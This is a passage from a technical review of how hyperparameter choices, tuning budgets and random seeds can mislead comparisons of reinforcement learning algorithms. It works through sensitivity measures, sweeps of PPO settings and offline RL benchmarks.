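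Fresh seeds give an unbiased estimate of the chosen setting's score, but the setting may still be the wrong one. Suppose two values of λ have true scores of 60 and 65, with the same noise as before. The sweep picks the worse one 27% of the time with three seeds each, and 13% of the time with ten. *Quantity vs. Quality* (2020) notes that, in tuning generally, the best setting observed may not be the best on average over many seeds. Patterson and colleagues therefore think the two-stage method is likely to underestimate what an algorithm can do. They also consider it overconfident, because a hundred fresh runs produce a narrow interval around a choice based on only ten. They still consider it a reasonable place to start.

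They also propose a way to account for uncertainty in the choice of setting that needs less computation, which is to bootstrap the whole sweep and pick the best setting again in each resample. The spread of the results shows how much the tuned score depends on luck. But their inequality also applies to the resampled data, so the average of the resampled maxima is at least as high as the original maximum. In the example with five settings and three seeds, resampling would add roughly two more points to the 6.7. The method is useful for measuring spread, but an unbiased score still needs fresh runs.

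### A reanalysis of published Atari results

Agarwal and colleagues measured how much luck affected a set of published comparisons. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games on which each algorithm gets only two to three hours of play on each game. Most earlier papers had trained three or five times per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times per game, using the published settings unless they had a stated reason to change them. They then repeatedly drew small samples of these runs to see what a typical paper might have found.

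The usual summary score on this benchmark, the median over games, varied a great deal. Detecting a true improvement of 25% took about 25 runs per game, and detecting one of 10% took about 100. Two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm could still differ by 20%. The reported scores ranked the algorithm OTR above DER, but the larger set of runs suggested that DER may be better.

The median is also biased when there are few runs. For SPR, one of the five algorithms, the expected median differed by 0.03 between 5 and 100 runs, while SPR's average improvement over a rival was only 0.08. The IQM's bias was typically about a tenth of the median's.

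Agarwal and colleagues also found a real example of apparent gains like the worthless regulariser's. The paper that introduced SUNRISE, another Atari algorithm, tried eight settings on each game with three runs each, and reported the best setting for every game. Agarwal and colleagues gave its baseline, DER, a dummy hyperparameter with no effect on training, then picked the best of eight "settings" for each game. This reproduced much of SUNRISE's reported gain. For normally distributed scores, the procedure adds about 0.8 standard deviations to every game. Choosing one of eight settings for all 26 games together would add only about 0.16, because good luck on some games tends to cancel bad luck on others.

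CURL, one of the five algorithms, had a different problem because its reported score was the highest of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by the same rule, DER did far better than CURL.

For several published improvements on Procgen, a set of 16 procedurally generated games, a run of the supposedly better algorithm had a 50% to 70% chance of beating a run of the older one on a randomly chosen game. For one, the chance was between 40% and 50%, so the older algorithm won at least as often. A figure of 60% can still reflect a real but modest improvement, and it does not measure the size of the wins. But the evidence for many of these claims was much weaker than the original papers implied.

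### Real gains that depend on the tuning

Apart from the effect of noise, unequal tuning can produce gains that persist on any number of new seeds but disappear when someone else uses the method or tunes the baseline properly.

One common cause is choosing a separate λ for each task. Suppose the new algorithm scores 80 on task A and 50 on task B at λ = 0.01, and 50 on A and 80 on B at λ = 0.1. Its average is 80 if each task gets its own λ, but 65 if both tasks share either value. A baseline that scores 70 on both tasks with a single setting therefore looks worse than the new algorithm when λ is tuned per task, but better when λ is shared. The average of 80 is still relevant to someone who can retune λ on every new task.

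*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends choosing settings on some tasks and comparing algorithms only on others. The choice of settings is still noisy. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments that chose settings on two of six tasks and then scored them on all six. The conclusions varied more when settings were chosen using three seeds each than when they were chosen using a hundred, although every final score came from 250 seeds.

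The search range can also favour one algorithm. If a researcher developed a new method around λ = 0.01, a sweep over 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 covers its optimum, but the baseline might work best at 0.3, particularly if the two algorithms scale their rewards differently. Using the same range for both would then be unfair to the baseline. Choi and colleagues make this argument about optimisers, because two closely related forms of momentum have a hyperparameter with the same name, but one works with larger values. They searched a separate range for each optimiser and checked that the best values did not lie at the edges.

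A baseline may also use hyperparameter values that suit a different task. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning under safety constraints, shows that a small change can reverse a ranking. On one task, lowering PPO's clipping range ε from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of three baselines from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of FOCOPS, which had outperformed them.

A fourth distortion comes from trying more settings for one algorithm than for the other. Suppose the baseline gets six learning rates, while the regularised version gets the same six at each of five values of λ. With three seeds per setting and no true differences between settings, the best observed score is expected to be 71.8 among the 30 settings and 67.3 among the six. Re-evaluating the chosen settings on fresh seeds removes that 4.5-point gap, but if the settings do differ, the larger search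 is also more likely to find one that really is better. Omi and colleagues found that the best observed score was still rising at the end of a 200-trial search, although most of the gain came in the first 25 to 50 trials. Patterson and colleagues suggest, as a minimum, giving each algorithm the same number of settings, such as six values for an algorithm with one hyperparameter, and three values of one hyperparameter combined with two of the other for an algorithm with two.

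Ablations, experiments that remove one component to measure its contribution, go wrong if the researcher tests only one λ and doesn't retune the other settings. Suppose a method scores 75 at λ = 0.1 with a learning rate tuned for that value, and 60 at λ = 0 with the same learning rate. If λ = 0 would score 73 with its own best learning rate, the regulariser adds only two of the apparent 15 points. The other 13 come from using a learning rate tuned for only one version. This is a realistic worry, since Ahmed and colleagues found that the best learning rate can depend heavily on how random the policy is.

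### Opposite conclusions from two reasonable searches

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, examine how the choice of hyperparameter search can decide the result of a comparison. Their example is from image classification, but the same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning. They repeated a well-known comparison in which Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, did worse than SGD. The original search had tuned the learning rate but left Adam's other hyperparameters at their defaults, including a small constant ε (unrelated to PPO's ε). When Cooper and colleagues tuned ε too, the difference disappeared. Adam comes very close to momentum when ε is large, and the original search had in effect excluded those settings.

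Both results had narrow confidence intervals, but the intervals measured only the variation between runs within each search. The results disagreed because the searches were different, and the significance tests did not account for that difference. The choice of search is hard to treat as random, because nobody draws a search range from a known distribution.

Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon who wants to mislead the reader. The demon can run any search within a time budget t and can delete results it dislikes. A method of drawing conclusions is safe if no demon with that budget could reliably get the reader to believe "A is better than B" with one search and the opposite with another. In principle, a reader can always make their method safe by accepting a claim only when no search within the budget would support its negation, but this is very hard to check in practice.

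They therefore propose a version for random search. The researcher runs many random settings, splits them into groups, and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. They prove that this is safe if the ranges a researcher might reasonably search do not differ too much. The number of groups needed grows only with the square root of the demon's budget, but exponentially with the permitted difference between ranges, so the method is practical only when people largely agree on what to search.

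They tested a looser version, with 200 runs per optimiser and 10,000 random subsamples. About 79% of the subsamples supported the conclusion that SGD was not better than Adam. That is enough to accept the conclusion if the threshold is 75% agreement, but at 80% the result is inconclusive. The method protects against contradictory conclusions but does not guarantee a correct one. More practically, they advise widening the search range until performance starts to fall, and stating how the range was chosen. For λ, that means continuing the sweep past the best value in both directions, for the baseline's coefficients as well as the new method's.

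### When competitive tuning is legitimate

Extensive tuning is reasonable when the aim is to find out what a method can do at its best. Patterson and colleagues accept this as one of three legitimate purposes of tuning, alongside understanding how the hyperparameters affect the algorithm and predicting how it will perform in deployment. If a new method fails on a task even after extensive tuning, the problem is probably the method. Choi and colleagues add that a careful practitioner would tune everything that matters, so a comparison that uses default hyperparameters may test versions of the algorithms that nobody should use.

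The reply works well when the user can also tune on the task, as when the goal is to solve a simulated problem, provided that both algorithms get a comparable search and the final scores come from fresh seeds. It works badly when the user cannot experiment, as in Patterson and colleagues' example of cooling a data centre, where trying even a handful of settings on the real system may be unrealistic. In that case, a method that scores 75 over a wide range of λ may be a better choice than one that scores 80 at a single value.

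Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, consider an extreme case of this objection, an algorithm that treats every number in its policy as a hyperparameter. Once tuning has found a good policy, the algorithm performs superbly without learning anything. Ordinary tuning does the same to a lesser degree, since a well-chosen λ already contains information about how much exploration the task needs. They propose evaluating only "complete" algorithms, which need no tuning by hand. They make existing algorithms complete by drawing the hyperparameters at random for each run, so bad draws lower the algorithm's measured performance. But someone still has to choose the distribution, and a narrow one around the best λ would bring back the original problem.

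*Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) compares optimisers at several search budgets to show which does best with few trials and which with many.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that running an algorithm N times and keeping the best result is a different algorithm, and that the N runs amount to a single trial of it. They are answering the possible defence that reporting the best of N runs is justified because a user would also keep the best of N. The same reasoning applies to tuning. If the search is part of the method, a whole sweep counts as one run, and estimating the method's typical result requires repeating the sweep.

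Eimer and colleagues did this on a small scale, repeating each search three times and testing each result on ten new seeds. Their results also show that equal numbers of runs do not guarantee equally good tuning. On three Procgen games, the published settings for IDAAC, a specialised algorithm, had taken 810 training runs to find. DEHB got a slightly better average rank with a budget of 16 full runs, though three games are too few to settle which search is better.

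## Experiments in simulated control: sweeps over many settings

Simulated robots and small control problems run fast enough for researchers to train an algorithm thousands or even millions of times, so most direct measurements of how much a score depends on the settings come from these tasks.

### Networks, code and seeds

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, compared four algorithms, mainly on the simulated robots Hopper and HalfCheetah. They changed one choice at a time, kept the rest at default values and ran five seeds per setting. With PPO, replacing a policy network of two 64-unit layers with one of 400 and 300 units cut the return on Hopper from 2,790 to 61, and on HalfCheetah from 2,201 to −1,180. The larger network probably needed a different learning rate or clipping range, because its updates moved the policy about 34 times as far,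 measured by KL divergence.

They also ran three public implementations of TRPO, a predecessor of PPO that puts a hard limit on the KL divergence of each update. With the same settings, the three scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. A researcher who used the weakest one as a baseline could beat it without having a better algorithm.

DDPG, a robot-control algorithm with no entropy bonus, failed to learn in one HalfCheetah experiment when the rewards were multiplied by less than 0.01. So reward scale can affect learning through the training of the networks, as well as by changing the relative weight of λ.

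Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and a few of those splits will look extreme by chance. The experiment shows that results from five seeds can be badly misleading, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

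In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and soft actor-critic 100 times on each of 59 control tasks, always with the same default settings. Only about 32% of the sets of scores were compatible with a normal distribution. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of PPO runs failed. In a sweep with three seeds per setting, a setting with that failure rate has a 34% chance of producing no failures.

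The number of hyperparameters has also grown. Adkins and colleagues counted 16 in DQN, 25 in Rainbow, 34 in the 2020 Atari agent Agent57 and 41 in DreamerV3, a 2023 algorithm that learns a model of its environment. PPO has 24. Soft actor-critic has 22, including a target entropy and a step size for adjusting λ, so learning λ during training does not reduce the number. Trying every combination of three values for each of PPO's 24 hyperparameters would take about 282 billion settings, so every sweep has to leave most hyperparameters fixed.

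### Two measures of sensitivity

Adkins and colleagues propose to report how much of an algorithm's score depends on retuning it for every task. Let Γ(e, h) be the normalised score on task e at setting h, averaged over seeds, and let E be the set of tasks. The hyperparameter sensitivity is

$$\Phi=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e}\max_{h}\Gamma(e,h)\;-\;\max_{h}\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e}\Gamma(e,h)$$

The first term is the per-task tuned score, which uses the best setting for each task, and the second is the shared-setting score, which uses one setting for all tasks.

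Suppose algorithm A has one hyperparameter, λ, and algorithm B scores 0.75 whatever its λ.

| | Low λ | Middle λ | High λ | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A on task 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| A on task 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A, average of both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| B, average of both | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Algorithm A scores higher than algorithm B, 0.9 to 0.75, if each task gets its own regularisation coefficient λ, but B scores higher, 0.75 to 0.6, if the tasks share one. A's sensitivity, the drop in its score when the tasks share λ, is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and B's is zero.

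Two algorithms can have the same sensitivity although one needs a single hyperparameter retuned and the other needs a dozen. The second measure, effective hyperparameter dimensionality, counts how many need retuning. Let h* be the best shared setting. The measure is the smallest number of hyperparameters that must depart from h* on at least one task for the average score to reach 95% of the per-task tuned score:

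$$d=\min_{\{h^e\}}\;\#\{\,i:\;h^e_i\neq h^*_i\ \text{for some } e\,\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_e\Gamma(e,h^e)\;\ge\;\frac{0.95}{|E|}\sum_e\max_h\Gamma(e,h)$$

For A, the shared setting reaches only 0.6, which is below 95% of 0.9 (0.855), so λ needs retuning and d = 1. For B, d = 0.

### PPO at 625 settings

Adkins and colleagues applied both measures to PPO and six variants that each add a form of normalisation. They tuned four hyperparameters: the learning rates of the policy network and the value network, the entropy coefficient λ, and a return-mixing parameter. The return-mixing parameter sets how far PPO's estimates of future reward rely on rewards it received rather than on the value network's predictions. They tested every combination of five values for each hyperparameter, 625 settings in all, with λ at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. They ran each of the seven algorithms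 200 times at every setting on each of five simulated robots (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d), more than 4.3 million runs in total.

Each run's score was its average return over the whole of training, which rewards fast learning. Settings at which an algorithm diverged in more than 10% of runs were discarded. For the remaining settings, scores were averaged over only the runs that did not diverge, which somewhat overstates the performance of settings that diverge occasionally.

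Three of the variants rescale the advantages. One subtracts the mean of each small batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Another divides by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent return estimates, and the third does the same but never divides by less than a fixed threshold. A fourth variant compresses the value network's targets with the symlog function, which turns 1,000 into 6.9 and −1,000 into −6.9. The other two normalise the robot's observations, either with symlog or by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation.

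Since the shared-setting score equals the per-task tuned score minus the sensitivity, the direction of its change follows from the other two.

| Variant | Per-task tuned score | Sensitivity | Shared-setting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantages, by batch mean and deviation | higher | higher, by less | higher |
| Advantages, by percentiles | higher | higher, by more | lower |
| Advantages, by percentiles with threshold | higher | higher, by more | lower |
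| Value targets, symlog | lower | perhaps slightly higher | lower |
| Observations, either method | about the same | perhaps slightly lower | unclear |

No variant clearly improved both measures. Both forms of percentile scaling beat plain PPO when each robot had its own setting but lost to it when all five robots shared one. This is the reversal between A and B, seen in a real experiment. These results are point estimates, and the confidence intervals cover the tuned score and the sensitivity separately, so it is hard to say how certain the reversal is.

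One argument for rescaling advantages was that it makes λ easier to choose across tasks, and the results give this some support. For plain PPO, if only two hyperparameters can be retuned for each robot, the best pair is λ and the return-mixing parameter. With percentile scaling, λ is the least useful of the four to retune. But retuning the two learning rates matters more than it does for plain PPO, so performance depends more on tuning overall.

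The best values of λ also varied less across robots with percentile scaling. For plain PPO, Adkins and colleagues list one setting per robot, apparently the best, and its λ is 0.001 on Hopper and Swimmer, 0.01 on Ant and HalfCheetah, and 0.1 on Walker2d. With percentile scaling, the listed values are all 0.001 or 0.01. The sweep is good evidence that λ = 1 and λ = 10 are too high for these robots. However, 0.001 is the lowest value in the grid, so the true optimum on some robots may be lower, and without λ = 0 the sweep can't show whether the entropy bonus helps at all.

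Adkins and colleagues acknowledge that both measures depend on the choice of tasks, and that someone could make an algorithm look less sensitive by adding easy tasks on which every setting does well. The five robots are similar, which makes the amount of sensitivity found more surprising, but the results give little evidence about other kinds of task. Dropping one robot at a time shifted the numbers but did not change the overall pattern much. The rewards may also have been too similar in size for the benefits of symlog to appear. A finer grid might contain a compromise value that suits every task, which would lower the measured sensitivity, or a sharper optimum for each task, which would raise it. Another method of normalising scores could also give different results.

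Sweeps with few runs per setting can also exaggerate sensitivity, because choosing the best setting for each task benefits more from lucky runs than choosing one setting for all tasks, as in the SUNRISE comparison. If all 625 settings were equally good on five tasks and the noise were normally distributed, the measured sensitivity with three seeds per setting would still be about one standard deviation of a single run. With the 200 runs that Adkins and colleagues used, it would be about 0.12 standard deviations.

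### An earlier study that found little effect

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained more than 250,000 agents on a similar set of robots, with Humanoid in place of Swimmer. They wrote a single program with more than 50 adjustable design choices. When they drew every choice at random, the agents learned little or nothing. They therefore sorted the choices into eight thematic groups and varied one group at a time, always together with the learning rate, while keeping the rest at values known to work. They ran each setting with three seeds.

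For each value of a choice, Andrychowicz and colleagues report the 95th percentile of the scores of all the settings that include it. This is roughly the score to expect from tuning the other choices in the group with 20 random tries. The measure suits a reader with a modest tuning budget, but it favours methods that are easy to tune. They noticed this when comparing PPO's clipped objective with five alternatives, and repeated the comparison with the main hyperparameter of each objective at its best value. PPO still scored highest on the two hardest robots, Ant and Humanoid. Clipping ranges of 0.2 and 0.3 did reasonably well on every robot, but 0.1 or 0.5 did better on some.

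Performance depended heavily on how random the policy was before training, which papers rarely mention. It improved considerably when the initial actions varied fairly little and were centred on zero whatever the robot observed. Giving the policy network's last layer smaller initial weights alone improved performance on Humanoid by 66%. An entropy bonus also controls randomness, so the best λ may well depend on how random the policy is at the start, and papers that use the same λ may start from different policies.

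Dividing advantages by their standard deviation in each batch made little difference in the study by Andrychowicz and colleagues, whereas Adkins and colleagues found that it raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity. The entropy bonus may partly explain the difference. Andrychowicz and colleagues seem to have had no bonus in their base configuration, since they remark that their experiment on network design did not use one. Without a bonus, multiplying all the advantages by a constant has little effect, because the Adam optimiser largely cancels the overall size of the gradient. In the sweep by Adkins and colleagues, λ was always at least 0.001, so rescaling the advantages also changed the relative weight of the bonus. They also switched off the other forms of normalisation, which may have increased the effect of this one.

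### Varying one hyperparameter at a time

Eimer and colleagues tested a wider mix of tasks, including a pendulum, small grid mazes and simulated robots. They varied 11 hyperparameters of PPO, 7 of soft actor-critic and 8 of DQN, with five seeds per value. The worst value scored within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. This number depends on how extreme the tested values were, since any wide enough range includes a value that ruins training. For comparing algorithms, it is more useful to know that the clipping range, which researchers rarely tune, could determine whether PPO succeeded or failed on Ant.

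One or two hyperparameters accounted for most of the variation on each task, but which ones mattered differed between tasks. For PPO, the learning rate mattered most on Acrobot, the clipping range on the pendulum and the return-mixing parameter in the mazes. Tuning only the learning rate and λ will therefore miss the important hyperparameter on some tasks. Eimer and colleagues recommend tuning as many hyperparameters as possible.

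Average scores mostly changed gradually as each hyperparameter varied, including λ and the clipping range. The curves for individual seeds were much less smooth, and some seeds collapsed even at a good value. Eimer and colleagues conclude that noise between seeds is probably a bigger obstacle to tuning than the shape of the average curve.

They also found few complex interactions between hyperparameters, which would make tuning easier, but their evidence comes from only two simple tasks, the pendulum and Acrobot. Andrychowicz and colleagues expected strong interactions, so they included the learning rate in every group. In their experiments on policy noise, Ahmed and colleagues found one on Hopper and Walker. It seems safer to assume that λ and the learning rate interact until a sweep shows otherwise.

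Eimer and colleagues then tested whether automated search could handle larger sets of hyperparameters. On Acrobot, they tuned PPO's learning rate alone, then the learning rate together with λ and the number of passes over each batch, and finally all 11 hyperparameters. Each search had a budget of ten full training runs. Lower scores are better.

| Search method | Learning rate only | With λ and passes | All 11 |
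|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 71 | 72 | 71 |
| Random search | 78 | 80 | 83 |
| PB2 | 94 | 193 | 305 |

PB2 trains several agents side by side and changes their hyperparameters during training. The scores in the table come from the seeds that the search used. On those seeds, DEHB and random search handled λ and nine further hyperparameters with almost no loss in performance, but DEHB's score of 71 for all 11 hyperparameters rose to 341 on new seeds. The table shows that a search can find a run that scores well in a large space, which is easier than finding a setting that works well across seeds.

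The comparison on three harder robots is more convincing, because Eimer and colleagues tuned with five seeds and tested on ten new ones. With a budget of 16 full runs, DEHB had an average rank of 1.3, against 1.7 for the published PPO settings. With 64 runs, the ranks were 1.0 and 1.3. Random search ranked worse with 64 runs than with 16, apparently because it overfitted its tuning seeds. Three robots is a small sample, and nobody knows how much effort went into the published settings.

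### Whether good settings carry over

If good settings carried over from one task to another, researchers could tune once and reuse the result. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested on Atari games whether settings carry over. They cite the Atari 100k benchmark, which allows only short training, as a warning. A new algorithm, SimPLe, beat Rainbow on it, but Rainbow's settings came from training runs hundreds of times longer. Other researchers then retuned Rainbow for short training, named the result DER, and beat SimPLe with it.

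Obando-Ceron and colleagues varied 12 hyperparameters of DER and of DrQ(ε), a variant of DQN, on 26 games with five seeds. They trained for both 100,000 actions and 40 million frames of play (about 10 million actions), about 108,000 runs in total. They wanted to know whether the values of a hyperparameter keep the same order when something else changes. They decided against Kendall's τ, partly because it can give extreme results when two settings perform almost equally, and used their own score, which gives similar ranks to values whose results overlap. The score is the gap between a value's highest and lowest rank across, say, the games, divided by the number of values minus one and averaged over all values. Zero means that the order never changes. If three batch sizes rank 1, 2, 3 on one game and 3, 2, 1 on another, the gaps are 2, 0 and 2, and the score is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67.

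Good values mostly carried over between the two algorithms, with scores below 0.5, which is not very surprising because both are forms of Q-learning. Good values mostly did not carry over between short and long training. For example, the best value changed for a small constant in Adam that mainly prevents division by zero. Good values carried over least well between games. The best batch sizes for Kangaroo were close to the worst for Gopher. Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that no single setting will do well on every game.

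The study's 12 hyperparameters did not include an entropy or KL coefficient, so it provides no direct evidence about λ. It is, however, evidence against the usual practice of tuning on a few games and testing on the full set.

In *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) base a benchmark on using a shared setting across tasks, accepting that this will lower performance. This is the published version of the benchmark whose two-task experiments appear above. They first measured how often ordinary per-task tuning ranks algorithms wrongly. They ran four algorithms 250 times at each of 48 or 72 settings on six small tasks, and treated the ranking from all the runs as correct. They then resampled the runs to simulate 10,000 papers with fewer seeds. The table gives the percentage of simulated papers that ranked the four algorithms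 wrongly.

| Task | 3 runs per setting | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47 | 31 | 22 | 1 |
| Cartpole | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cliff World | 54 | 19 | 14 | 0 |
| Lunar Lander | 16 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Mountain Car | 22 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Puddle World | 18 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

To use the benchmark, a researcher runs every setting a few times on every task, converts each score to the share of all runs on that task that did worse, and picks the setting with the highest average. The researcher then reruns that setting many times with new seeds. With three tuning runs per setting and task, and 250 runs in the last step, the benchmark ranked the four algorithms correctly in all 10,000 simulated papers.

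The benchmark and the table are not fully comparable, because the benchmark is judged on one overall ranking and the table counts separate rankings on six tasks. Rankings on single tasks still varied under the benchmark. Its perfect record also applies only to these six tasks. When tuning in the simulated papers used two randomly chosen tasks, with three seeds, and testing used all six, only about 40% of the papers had the right order.

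DeepQ, a version of DQN with a simpler error measure, looked reliable when tuned separately for each task. But with the best setting shared across tasks, it did worse than random play on Cliff World and Lunar Lander.

Patterson and colleagues then used the benchmark to settle a disagreement about DDPG, which explores by adding random noise to its actions. Some researchers thought that noise which drifts smoothly over time works better than independent noise at each step. With 36 settings on 28 control tasks, three tuning runs each and 30 runs for the final test, they found no meaningful difference, and the smooth noise did better on only 10 tasks. The tie is convincing because both versions had the same search. The same procedure would work unchanged for comparing an entropy bonus with another way of keeping a policy random, although it would still favour the method with the better-chosen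 range of λ.

### A new method against an entropy bonus

Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, proposes a method that leaves out the entropy bonus and reweights the updates instead. Ordinary policy gradient multiplies each update by the action's advantage A. Osband multiplies it by a further factor between 0 and 1,

$$w=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-A\,\ell/\eta)},\qquad \ell=-\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

where η is a constant. An unlikely action that turned out well gets a weight near 1, an unlikely action that turned out badly gets a weight near 0, and an action that the policy already favours gets about a half.

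The method is an alternative to the entropy bonus, so Osband swept the coefficients of both, η for the method and λ for the bonus. The test was digit recognition rather than control. The program saw an image of a handwritten digit, guessed which digit it was, and learned only whether the guess was right. With ordinary policy gradient, a small λ made almost no difference and a large λ made the guesses too random. The new method had a lower error than any tested λ, over a wide range of η. Sweeping λ makes this a better comparison than one with a single default value, and Osband averaged the results over 100 seeds. However, the learning rate was apparently the same at every λ, so the results may understate what a well-tuned entropy bonus can do. The task is also a single decision among ten answers, which gives the bonus little chance to show any benefit from exploration over many steps.

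The control experiments cover 28 simulated tasks with three seeds each. The new method used η = 1 throughout, matched or beat the best baseline on most tasks, and was never the worst method. Using one value everywhere is a strength, but η has the same scale problem as λ, because multiplying the advantages by ten has the same effect on w as dividing η by ten. Osband normalised the rewards for every method, which probably helped η = 1 work on all the tasks.

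Each baseline also had one setting for all 28 tasks, but Osband checked those settings on only one task, swinging up a pole on a cart. On that task, no clipping range between 0.01 and 100 was much better than PPO's usual 0.2. But PPO collapsed on a different task, making a simulated human run, and the sweeps by Andrychowicz and colleagues and by Eimer and colleagues both suggest that the best clipping range differs between tasks. PPO might therefore have done better with a setting chosen across several tasks.

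Osband also compared the method with separate implementations of MPO and soft actor-critic, which adjusts its own λ. Both had been extensively tuned for each task, but the new method still had the lowest average shortfall from the best score. This is the strongest evidence for the method on control tasks, because the baselines had the advantage in tuning. With three seeds per task, the result is better evidence about the average over the 28 tasks than about any single task.

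## Experiments with fixed datasets: how tuning changes the ranking of algorithms

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset, such as logs of a robot steered by people, without letting the policy try out actions. It suits tasks where trial and error would be slow, expensive or dangerous. The regularisation coefficient λ probably matters more here than in ordinary training, because it controls how far the policy may move from the actions in the data, and therefore how much it relies on value estimates that have not been checked by trying the actions.

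An example with a single decision shows the problem. With a KL penalty of weight λ towards the policy that produced the data, the best policy multiplies each action's probability in the data by exp(estimated value/λ) and rescales. Suppose a good action worth 1 makes up 20% of the data, a poor action worth 0 makes up 79.9%, and a third action, also worth 0, makes up the remaining 0.1%. The algorithm has seen the third action so rarely that it estimates its value as 3.

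| λ | Probability of the misjudged action | Average value by the algorithm's estimates | True average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 2.52 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

A policy that copied the data would earn 0.20. The learned policy earns only slightly more than that at λ = 10, almost three times as much at λ = 0.5, and nothing at λ = 0.1. The algorithm's own estimate of what the policy earns is highest at λ = 0.1, the worst setting, so it is useless for choosing λ.

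Im, Kolobov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies*, describe the same trade-off in robot learning. They say the best coefficient is very sensitive to reward scale, dataset diversity and model capacity. They point out that large sweeps are feasible in simulation but too expensive and risky on real robots.

Choosing λ by training a policy at each value, testing them all in the environment and keeping the best requires the interaction that offline learning is meant to avoid. Anyone who can safely run thirty half-trained policies on a robot could also use those runs to collect more data. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica et al., 2025) reports that many offline RL researchers tune this way without saying how many tests they ran, so their scores partly reflect different tuning budgets.

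### How four algorithms set the coefficient

Wu and colleagues chose the regularisation coefficient for BRAC (behaviour regularised actor-critic), their 2019 algorithm, by sweeping 30 settings on each dataset.

CQL (conservative Q-learning), which Kumar and colleagues published in 2020, acts on the value estimates instead of the policy. It adds a term to the value network's training that lowers the estimates for randomly sampled actions. In the example above, this would lower the mistaken 3. λ weights the extra term. Some versions adjust λ during training to hold the gap between the estimates for sampled actions and those for actions in the dataset near a threshold, which the researcher then has to choose.

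TD3+BC (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021) adds a penalty to TD3, a robot-control algorithm, on the squared distance between the policy's action and the action in the data. "BC" stands for behaviour cloning, training a policy only to copy the dataset. Jackson and colleagues list a fixed weight of 1 on the penalty and a weight between 1 and 4 on the value term, which is equivalent to λ between 1 and 0.25. TD3+BC also rescales the value term within each batch, so the same λ can suit tasks with rewards of different sizes.

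ReBRAC (Tarasov and colleagues, 2023) applies TD3+BC's kind of penalty to both the policy update and the value estimate, as BRAC does, but gives each its own coefficient. Jackson and colleagues give a range of 0.0005 to 1 for the policy coefficient and 0 to 0.1 for the value coefficient. The policy range spans a factor of 2,000, compared with 4 for TD3+BC. ReBRAC also uses deeper networks and larger batches, and its reported settings differ between datasets. If ReBRAC scores higher than TD3+BC, the difference could therefore come from the separate coefficients, the networks or the larger search.

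### Tuning ten algorithms on 114 datasets

JumpStart is the largest test of how tuning affects such comparisons. Omi and colleagues trained 162,864 policies for it, using nearly a million GPU-hours. Half of the 114 datasets come from simulated robots and mazes, which have continuous actions, and half from Atari games, which have discrete actions. The researchers tried up to 200 settings of each algorithm on each dataset and scored every final policy over 100 episodes.

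Two of the ten algorithms, behaviour cloning and BCP, only copy the data, and BCP copies only the better episodes. Four others, CQL, ReBRAC, BCQ and IQL (implicit Q-learning), estimate values. BCQ considers only actions close to those in the dataset, while IQL copies the dataset's actions but gives more weight to those that turned out well. IQL has no penalty, but its "temperature" plays the same role as λ, since a low value makes it copy all the actions about equally and a high value makes it favour those with the best estimates. The other four, Decision Transformer, ACT, VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy, use larger generative models to predict actions.

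To see what tuning changed, Omi and colleagues also ran the original code of five algorithms with three seeds, using the published settings or those for the most similar published dataset. On the 49 datasets in both sets of results, BCQ did better than IQL with the published settings, but after tuning IQL did better on both the IQM and the optimality gap.

This is good evidence against borrowing settings from earlier papers, but it does not isolate the effect of λ. The search varied all the main hyperparameters at once, and most of the tuned models also used different code. The published settings were also at a disadvantage because they came from D4RL, an older collection of similar but not identical datasets.

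Tuning did not make every weak algorithm competitive. CQL still came last on the continuous tasks after the full search, and its original code did about as well as the tuned version where results existed for both. On Atari, CQL came third of five.

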